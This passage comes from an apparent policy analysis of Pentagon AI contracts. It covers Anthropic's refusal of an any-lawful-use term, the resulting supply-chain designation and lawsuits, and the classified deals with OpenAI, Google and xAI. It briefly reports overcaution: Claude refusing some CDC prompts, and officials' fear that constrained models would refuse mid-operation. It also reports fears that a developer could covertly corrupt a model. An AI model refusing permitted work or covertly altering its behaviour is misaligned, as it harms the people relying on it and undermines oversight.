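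The Pentagon could still have influenced developers before it paid them anything, if they changed their rules in the hope of future contracts. Anthropic's exceptions are the strongest evidence of this, because they applied only to government users and the company probably wrote them with those customers in mind. OpenAI and Google changed their rules for everyone, which leaves more possible explanations. One is that Silicon Valley's taboo on defense work was fading, as Mathews (2025) describes in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*.

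Some developers also had their own reasons for wanting this work. In a 2026 statement about its dealings with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Since Anthropic was willing to lose that much for what it considers national security, it probably didn't need a $2 million payment to become interested in defense work.

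The awards alone show only that the four developers were willing to do military work and that the Pentagon wanted to try their products, not that any developer gave up a safety rule to win. The Pentagon seems to have accepted OpenAI's rules in June 2025. The company said that every use had to follow its usage policies, and one of its officials told Breaking Defense that these still prohibited developing or using weapons. The Pentagon later pushed for a term allowing any lawful use.

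### xAI's selection

About a week before the July awards, an update caused xAI's Grok chatbot to praise Hitler, post racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler". The CDAO may have chosen xAI before then, since it had said in June that more awards were weeks away. It could still have delayed the announcement or left xAI out, but did neither. When Mathews asked for comment, a Defense Department representative said the department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies.

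Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the Pentagon about xAI's award on September 10, 2025. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025) lists her concerns: Grok's record of misinformation and antisemitic posts, xAI's access to sensitive government data, and the possibility that Musk was improperly benefiting from his time in government. MeriTalk reported her warning that Grok's errors "could harm the DoD's strategic decision-making". Other lawmakers raised possible conflicts of interest over contracts for Musk's companies. It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever answered Warren's letter, but it later added Grok to GenAI.mil.

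Musk's relationship with the administration was more complicated than the criticism implies. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all his companies, which had received more than $38 billion in such contracts over the years. xAI won its award a month later. This doesn't settle whether political favor played a part in the award.

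The Pentagon does not seem to have made good behavior by a model a firm condition of the awards. The notices and the CDAO's announcement set no standard for what a model may say and mention no test that a model had to pass. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization often critical of the AI industry, argued that independent assessment of a supplier's claims had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. She accepted that some experimental projects can do without it, but argued that these could not, because the Pentagon had said they were for critical national security problems.

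The Pentagon's approach has some merit. A prototype can show whether a product works, and $2 million is a small amount to spend to learn that it doesn't. The Pentagon also had a security check before it let Grok into GenAI.mil, but that check covers whether a system can safely store and process data. A chatbot could pass it and still produce antisemitic answers. Because all four companies received the same initial sum, a developer that had invested more in safety got no extra money for it at this stage.

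### The effect of having four suppliers

Suppose the Pentagon wants a contract term that each developer has a 60% chance of refusing. With one possible supplier, it has a 40% chance of getting the term. With four that decide independently, its chance of finding at least one willing supplier rises to about 87%, even though each developer is as likely to refuse as before, because the chance that all four refuse is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

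Any developer that expects a rival to accept can conclude that its own refusal would only give the business to someone else and wouldn't stop the government from doing what the developer objects to. That weakens one of the main reasons to refuse.

The example exaggerates the advantage, because developers' decisions aren't independent. The developers hire from the same pool of engineers, and their employees and customers often object to the same things. If all four refuse for the same reason, having four suppliers is no better than having one. Having several suppliers also helps only if their models are good enough to replace each other and the buyer can install them where it needs them.

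The four awards gave the Pentagon a relationship with each developer, but for a long time it could not freely swap one company's models for another's. Gemini was the only one of the four companies' models on GenAI.mil for almost nine months. On classified networks, the military depended on Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes the wide use of Claude inside the department to Anthropic's arrangement with Palantir, which was already approved for classified work.

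The Pentagon took months to replace Claude. At the end of February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon was still preparing in mid-September to finish moving its classified AI work to other models by October. The next switch may be easier. The GenAI.mil portal now has models from three developers, and officials plan to offer frontier models on secret and top secret networks too. One official also told Vincent that the department was designing its systems to avoid depending on any single AI vendor.

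## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon had to replace Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term that would have let the department use the model for every lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human making the decision, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute is a good test of how far the government can push a frontier developer, because the Pentagon made an explicit demand and threatened much more than its own contracts with the company.

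### From negotiation to ultimatum

The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic's restrictions since 2024 without treating them as a security problem. It gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy for defense work permitted offensive cyber operations. Much of this history comes from Judge Rita Lin's account of largely undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

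In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged arguments and draft language by email from December 4 until March 4, 2026.

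Amodei defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. Claude might also collect more information about them than its user intended. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. More reliable models could eventually resolve the concern about weapons, but resolving the one about surveillance would probably require new laws.

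In a memorandum on AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the Pentagon's demand to all of its contracts for AI services, telling officials to include any-lawful-use language in each one. This left less room for compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his directive and encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own.

By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

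They met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires, and make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

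Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The orders against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon that already relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

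Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI platform for agencies, and ended the government-wide agreement it had announced the previous August. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Over the next few days the Treasury stopped using it, Homeland Security officials ordered firewall blocks, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

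The Pentagon did the formal paperwork after the announcement. Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

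On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. The Pentagon missed the September 1 deadline in its classified work.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The first, Section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The second, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the 2018 law as rarely used.

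| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that a federal agency buys |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Judge Lin struck down the designation on August 27 | The court upheld the designation on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

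Anthropic sued on March 9 in both the D.C. Circuit and an ordinary trial court. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, a company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The 2010 law has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in the trial court, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

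The first rulings went in opposite directions. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace".

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So for most of the year, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own purchases under one law but could not stop its contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

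### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin issued her final ruling on August 27, exactly six months after Trump's post. To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

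Lin found most of the evidence of motive in the government's own statements. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum, which contained the Pentagon's entire rationale, listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The government argued that it would have done the same to a company that refused without speaking publicly, but Lin did not believe it. Anthropic's limits had applied for two years without any recorded supply-chain concern, and Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute became public.

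She also found that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition, which covers the risk that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. In her reading, Congress was concerned with covert acts, not with a supplier openly holding out for a contract term.

The technical evidence also went against the Pentagon. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, or see what the military asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on March 17, but in his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government then argued that Anthropic might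 deliberately corrupt a future model. Lin answered that many suppliers could do that, and that the government had given no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic.

She also found serious procedural failures. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Hegseth had stated that less drastic measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that the Pentagon had considered any. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after suing, which violated its right to due process. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

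Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and MeriTalk noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor by lawful means. In terms of the bargaining condition, the ruling left the government in control of its own spending (G) but removed much of its power to threaten Anthropic's other business (S). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

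### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the 2018 law. The government had told the court that Lin's ruling was irrelevant because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026, No. 26-1049), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that Hegseth had complied with the 2018 law and the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation.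 They took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

The decision was unsurprising. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, had questioned at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth.

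The text of the 2018 law probably helped the Pentagon. It covers the risk that "any person", and not only an adversary, might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. An American company counts as a person, though calling it an adversary because of its position in a negotiation would be a stretch. It is less clear whether a contractual limit counts as manipulation. The majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, but Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

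Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the same definition. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summary has her arguing that Anthropic did meet it, but this is almost certainly a slip, since that would support the majority.)

The two outcomes are compatible because they concern different laws, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. The evidence is mixed on whether it would have designated a company that refused quietly. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth made the designation depend only on whether Anthropic accepted the term, which suggests that a quiet refusal would have been enough. But the meeting followed weeks of press coverage, and public anger better explains why the government went so far beyond its own supply chain. Perhaps the refusal would have led to some exclusion anyway, and the publicity made it much harsher.

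On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

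### The argument about a veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that a private company should not control lawful military operations. Elected officials and the officers under them are responsible for how America fights, while Amodei answers to Anthropic's board. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

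The limits could also be hard to apply under pressure. An analyst tracking a foreign spy ring may need to search the messages of thousands of people, some of them American. If the analyst and Anthropic's lawyers disagree about whether that is mass surveillance, the operation may have to wait. Michael said that Anthropic's negotiators had proposed on December 4 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. If that is accurate, it is the strongest fact in the Pentagon's favor, because no commander wants an operation to depend on reaching a company by phone.

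Anthropic can reply that its limits were only promises in a contract. The company could not see whether the Pentagon was breaking them or intervene if it was, so at most it could complain afterward or stop supplying new models. The Pentagon could also avoid the limits by buying a different model, and Hegseth had boasted that he had other vendors.

This reply works less well against Katsas's concern about models that are too constrained. A model can refuse a request because of how the developer trained it, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths. That risk is a good reason to test a model thoroughly and choose another if it fails,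 but it is not evidence that the supplier intends harm.

### The argument about sabotage

Anthropic argues that refusing a contract term is not a security threat. Companies routinely negotiate limits on how customers use their products, and if doing so made a supplier dangerous, the Pentagon could designate almost any company that bargained hard. The government's other conduct also suggests that it did not fear sabotage. It considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude and continued to negotiate after the designation. In April, officials from several agencies began discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency was deploying it.

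The Pentagon could reply that it does not need proof of a plot, because even a small risk may be too much for software that helps to plan attacks. A developer with strong moral objections to some military uses has more reason than its rivals to shape how its next model behaves in those situations, and testing might miss a subtle change.

The Pentagon had good reasons to stop buying Claude, but its evidence that Anthropic was a saboteur was very weak. Anthropic objected openly, whereas a developer that meant to corrupt its model would do better to sign the contract and say nothing. Penalizing open disagreement could also leave the Pentagon with suppliers that have the same objections but hide them.

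### What Anthropic lost by refusing

Anthropic's estimates provide rough values for G and S in the bargaining condition, G + S > C. All of its forecast public-sector revenue, about $500 million (G), was at risk because Hegseth had threatened to cut the company off from every agency. If S is $2 billion, the low end of its finance chief's estimate, the total is $2.5 billion. If the company thought it had an even chance of quickly winning court protection for its other business, S falls to $1 billion and the total to $1.5 billion.

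Anthropic refused, so these figures imply that it valued keeping its two limits (C) at more than $1.5 billion, or about 8% of the revenue it then expected for the year. This lower bound is very uncertain because the finance chief made his estimate after the refusal, and the estimate may include some of the government revenue already counted in G. If Anthropic's leaders thought there was a 50% chance that Hegseth was bluffing, the bound would fall to $750 million, which is still far more than the government was paying.

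Some of the threatened losses had begun before Lin's first order. Anthropic executives said under oath that a customer had paused a $15 million deal and that deals worth another $80 million were held up. The partner that had been using Claude for the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no role in weapons or surveillance, switched to a competing model. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and did not know what to do about products they had already built with Anthropic's help.

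By September, Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. The two sets of deals total $95 million, less than 5% of a $2 billion loss, and a delayed deal may still close. Anthropic's claim is difficult to check because its revenue was growing so quickly. The government cited that growth as proof that the designation had done little damage, but Lin gave the argument little weight.

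Anthropic's refusal also brought it new users, through the boycott of OpenAI, and support in court. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 outside briefs supported Anthropic, including briefs from 149 former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only outside brief for the Pentagon. The support for Anthropic did not win it the case, but it probably helped the company recruit staff and reassure nervous customers.

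Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It sold about $81 billion of shares in the base offering and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. The designation under the 2018 law was in force at the time, and the company had warned investors about the dispute in its prospectus. Investors evidently thought Anthropic could do without the Pentagon as a customer. They might have been more cautious if Hegseth's ban on its dealings with contractors had survived in court, because the ban put much more revenue at risk.

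### The effect on Anthropic's limits and on other suppliers

Anthropic kept both limits despite the pressure. It refused to drop them before the designation, and after losing in September it said it remained confident in its position. For these two limits, G + S was smaller than C even when the government made most of the threats it could.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions after the Pentagon demanded an any-lawful-use term, which is some evidence that the company wanted a deal enough to change its rules for one customer. But the negotiation failed, so the concession may never have taken effect. Anthropic made it before Hegseth threatened a designation, so the prospect of work on GenAI.mil may have influenced the company more than the threat did.

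Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which would also serve as a warning to other suppliers. The trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people who work in AI warned that professionals would become less willing to discuss the technology's risks. A supplier that accepts Lin's account of the motive might still refuse a term, but privately. Its limits would stay in place, but the public would find it harder to learn what the military had asked for.

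The D.C. Circuit's decision gives suppliers more reason to accept the term itself, because it raises S for any company that refuses. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors more uncertain. An integrator that builds a product around one model might have to rebuild it if the developer falls out with the Pentagon. The integrator may therefore prefer a developer that is unlikely to do so, which adds to the pressure to accept the term even if the government makes no further threats.

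Anthropic's survival might encourage other companies to refuse the Pentagon, but few could survive doing so. Anthropic had enough money to litigate in two courts for most of a year, whereas a startup that depends on the Pentagon could fail before a judge ruled. OpenAI could also have afforded to litigate, but it made its own agreement instead.

Congress could reduce the threat. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, mentions a defense bill that would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. If the final text changes only the 2010 law, the Pentagon could still use the 2018 law, under which it has already won.

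## What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to in 2026

OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, which allows the government to put their models to any lawful use. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to run their models on its classified networks. Their other terms seem to differ considerably. OpenAI says it kept control of the filters around its models and added language against spying on Americans. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks. xAI has disclosed almost nothing. Of the three, only OpenAI is known to have published any of its contract language, and it released only excerpts.

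### How the agreements came about

xAI signed first. On February 23 a defense official confirmed the agreement, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which had earlier reported that the company accepted "all lawful use". The Pentagon was already preparing for a break with Anthropic, whose Claude was then the only model on the military's most sensitive systems. It had contacted OpenAI to restart talks, though the two sides were not close, and officials insisted that OpenAI and Google would have to accept the same standard.

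OpenAI reached its agreement four days later, on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The next day it published excerpts from the deal and a defense of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated.

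Critics thought the agreement still left room for mass surveillance. It restricted the handling of "private information", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this term would have left out the location, browsing and financial records that data brokers sell. Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the text. On March 2 OpenAI published two more sentences, which prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" data. The parties had not yet formally signed the new language when Axios saw it.

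OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. The two published sentences do not contain that assurance, and The Intercept (2026) observed that outsiders could not check it because OpenAI had not released the contract.

The Pentagon accepted language from OpenAI that looks similar to part of what it had refused to accept from Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI had already conceded the principle, so the Pentagon could present the limit as a restatement of the law. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." The same official accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas", so ill feeling may also have played a part.

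Google followed at the end of April. It amended its existing Pentagon contract to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a report in The Information. Google has commented only in general terms, saying it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

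An any-lawful-use term governs what the customer does with a product the company supplies. It did not oblige Google to build other products the military wanted. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google had already withdrawn from a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, apparently the one that xAI and SpaceX entered.

On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which are for more sensitive work (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks*, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* permits "lawful operational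 use" and gives no other terms. Oracle (2026) used almost the same words and added no detail about limits.

Several of the eight companies mainly sell chips or cloud computing, and Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that another, Reflection, had not publicly released a model. She asked for the full contracts, whether they all had identical terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its limits.

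Putting the new models into use took months. In early March, xAI and OpenAI had signed, but neither company's models were ready for classified networks, according to Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Michael, who had an obvious interest in describing the change as a success, told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by September. Everything on the Maven platform had moved months earlier, and he said its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

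Michael expected the remaining work to move by the end of September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not seem to have announced whether it met that date, or to have voluntarily published any of the classified agreements. A lawsuit by The Intercept produced more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. One of the contracts covers OpenAI's classified deployment, but in September the outlet was still waiting for the equivalent contracts with the other developers.

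### The terms compared

In the table, "published" marks contract language that OpenAI has released, "company" marks OpenAI's description of its terms, "Pentagon" marks the May announcement, and "reported" marks information from journalists and their sources.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-lawful-use term | Accepted (published) | Accepted (reported) | Accepted (reported) |
| Uses named as excluded | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; independently directing autonomous weapons, or making other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human (published) | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight (reported) | Unknown |
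| Who judges lawfulness | The excerpts name nobody; in practice probably the Pentagon | Unknown; in practice probably the Pentagon | Unknown |
| Control of safety filters | OpenAI keeps full discretion (company) | Google adjusts them at the government's request (reported) | Unknown |
| Deployment | Cloud only, with no models on devices in the field (company) | Classified networks (Pentagon) | Classified networks (Pentagon) |
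| Company staff | Engineers and safety researchers with clearances take part (company) | Unknown | Unknown |
| In a disagreement | OpenAI can terminate if the government breaks the terms (company) | Google has no veto over lawful decisions (reported) | Unknown |

OpenAI and Google differ most on safety filters, which are programs that check what a user asks or what a model answers and can block it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read Google's reported terms to mean that if a filter stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove the obstacle (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). On that reading, the any-lawful-use term would apply to the software as well as to the contract.

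Google's exclusions are also weaker. PYMNTS quotes the reported clause, in which the parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" the two sensitive uses "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contracts normally impose a duty with "shall" or "will", and "should" sounds more like advice. The condition about human oversight may also apply to both uses, in which case the clause would not exclude mass surveillance supervised by a person. Google told Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026) that it remained committed to the consensus against these uses, but it attached the same condition.

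Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract included a guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and that Google's did not. But he warned that the public has seen only a small part of OpenAI's agreement and that other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

OpenAI's right to terminate may be less useful than it seems. To use it, the company would have to discover a violation and then be willing to break with the Pentagon, which has shown what it may do to a supplier after a dispute.

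The Pentagon also appears to have wanted to change how OpenAI's model behaves. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon requested a version with "minimal refusal rates" in a contract document released through The Intercept's lawsuit. The document is an update to the 2025 prototype agreement. A separate signed paper indicates that OpenAI accepted an update with the same number on February 6, three weeks before the classified deal.

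OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. But the lawsuit had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release is labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. So the Pentagon almost certainly asked for a model that refuses less, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed. If OpenAI's account is right, it turned down a demand about safety behavior and kept the Pentagon as a customer.

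### What a promise to obey the law adds

OpenAI's February text lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It says any handling of private information in intelligence work will comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and several other rules. It also excludes "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

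The opening words already exclude any use that breaks surveillance law, because such a use is not a lawful purpose. The promise in these sentences mainly makes an illegal use a breach of contract as well, which gives OpenAI a reason to terminate.

A contract for all lawful purposes permits every legal use, and adding a promise to obey the law doesn't change that. A flat ban does more because it rules out the uses it names even when they are legal.

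Suppose a security office at a naval base wants to find possible foreign spies nearby. It buys a year of phone location and web browsing records for the 500,000 people living in the area, then uses a model to profile each person and rank them by suspicion. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that buying such records and analyzing them with AI is currently legal, even though the result may amount to mass surveillance. The February text would probably have permitted the project, while a flat ban on mass surveillance of Americans would forbid it whatever the office's reasons.

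This is also why both sides could say they opposed mass surveillance. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considers it illegal. But if all of it were illegal, Anthropic's ban on it would not have restricted the Pentagon any further. Tech Policy Press inferred from Hegseth's insistence on any lawful purpose that the government thinks some of it is legal. The disagreement may be partly about what the term means. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, the government applies it to searching huge databases about citizens in bulk, but not to building them.

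OpenAI's March amendment moved its contract much closer to a flat ban. It names purchased data, so the naval base's project looks like the "deliberate tracking" it prohibits. A government lawyer would still have some arguments. "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA that may not include analyzing bought records. "Tracking" and "monitoring" could imply watching someone over time, which would exclude a single search for everyone who visited a certain address last month. And a project aimed at foreigners could sweep in many Americans unintentionally. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow surveillance of that kind.

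It is also unclear which version of the law applies. OpenAI says later changes in the law could not loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), a legal analysis from Answer.AI, argues the opposite, citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent for reading "lawful purposes" as whatever is lawful when the customer uses the product. Lawfare notes that the public can't tell how the "as they exist today" language works without seeing the whole agreement, and that the Pentagon is left to interpret any limits defined by reference to law.

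The weapons clause has the same weakness, with more serious consequences. It stops the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No American law bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren pointed out, and the main Pentagon policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. The Pentagon can also rewrite that policy itself. OpenAI's excerpt cites the policy by its date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but gives no date in the words about human control.

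### What agreeing cost

OpenAI faced the most visible backlash. Its deal led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee, Nolan reported, and protesters displayed mock killer robots in front of the Capitol. Altman conceded that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The backlash led to changes in the contract within three days. But OpenAI's revenue has grown so much since 2025 that the boycott can't have done much lasting commercial damage.

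Opposition at Google was smaller and had less effect. Hours before news of the deal broke, more than 560 employees published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, one Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Alex Turner, another DeepMind researcher, said publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called its terms "shameful". Google kept the deal and told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

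In 2018, several resignations and a petition with thousands of signatures made Google give up its work on drone footage. An engineer who resigned at that time told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened employees' position, and that Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. Some staff didn't know about the new deal or the letter. Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted the same term, and that refusing might expose it to the kind of trouble Anthropic was in.

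Google's cost of complying (C in the bargaining condition G + S > C) was probably lower in April than OpenAI's had been in February, because OpenAI had signed within hours of Anthropic's punishment and drew most of the anger. Each company that accepts the term makes it look more normal, which lowers C for the next one. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was relying on this, and hoped at least to get more transparency from the company.

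### Technical safeguards and contractual limits

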